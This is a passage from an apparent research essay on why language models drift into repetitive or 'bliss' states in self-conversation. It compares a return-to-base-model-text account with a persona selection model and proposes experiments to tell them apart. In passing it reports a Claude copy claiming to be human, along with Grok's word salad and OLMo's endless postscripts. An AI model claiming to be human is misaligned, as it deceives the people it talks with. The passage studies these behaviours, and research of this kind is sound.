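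The OLMo results fit poorly with the theory that models return to base-model text. The loops during supervised fine-tuning consisted of offers of assistance, which that stage teaches, and exact repetition was worse at step 6,000 than at step 1,000. Still, the tendency to repeat could come from pretraining, with post-training supplying the phrases. In Maiti and colleagues' experiment, two base models fell into repetition in 35 of 50 conversations.

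Post-trained models can still produce base-model text. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming notebook file. The Claude copy that claimed to be human after writing the user's label may be a similar case, and so may Grok's word salad. Researchers could test the Grok case on an open model with similar behaviour by comparing the probabilities that the base model and the post-trained model assign to each message. If the conversation is returning to base-model text, the base model's probabilities should rise relative to the post-trained model's as the mode sets in.

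In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters. The forum version, *the persona selection model*, describes each post-training example as evidence about the Assistant, which makes characters who would have written that reply more probable and others less so. Training a model to use old-fashioned bird names, for instance, can lead it to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the text of a conversation narrows further.

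If this applies to self-interaction, ten messages of mutual gratitude would be evidence about who is talking, and the model would continue as the sort of characters who write such messages. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate a whole story in which the Assistant is a character. That could explain the phases in Claude's conversations, since many stories about meditation move from excitement to stillness. They don't apply the idea to the bliss state, so this too is an inference.

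The internal evidence is favourable but general. Base models already contain something like the Assistant Axis, and OLMo's persona vectors survive post-training. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Persona Unlearning* that unwanted personas are also hard to remove. A standard method left one model able to reproduce far less of the original rude answers, but its score for forgetting the rude persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. A developer who tried to eliminate a mode by penalising only particular transcripts might face the same problem.

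Persona selection is also the hardest of these explanations to refute, because different characters can be proposed to explain different behaviours. A consultant character could explain GPT 5.2's contracts, an excited gamer could explain Grok's shouting, and a failed attempt at a helpful character could explain OLMo's endless postscripts. Marks and colleagues attribute some strange behaviour to such failures, in which a model simulates the Assistant badly. They also caution that the parts of a model that come from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account.

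To test fairly whether a mode involves a whole character, researchers would have to name the character before looking at its other traits. Suppose they predict that copies of a model in the bliss state are speaking as a spiritual teacher. They could interrupt the conversation with unrelated questions about money, medicine and politics, and ask the base model the same questions in a story about such a teacher. If both sets of answers shifted in the same direction, the mode would involve a whole character. If only the vocabulary had changed, amplified habits of style would be a simpler explanation.
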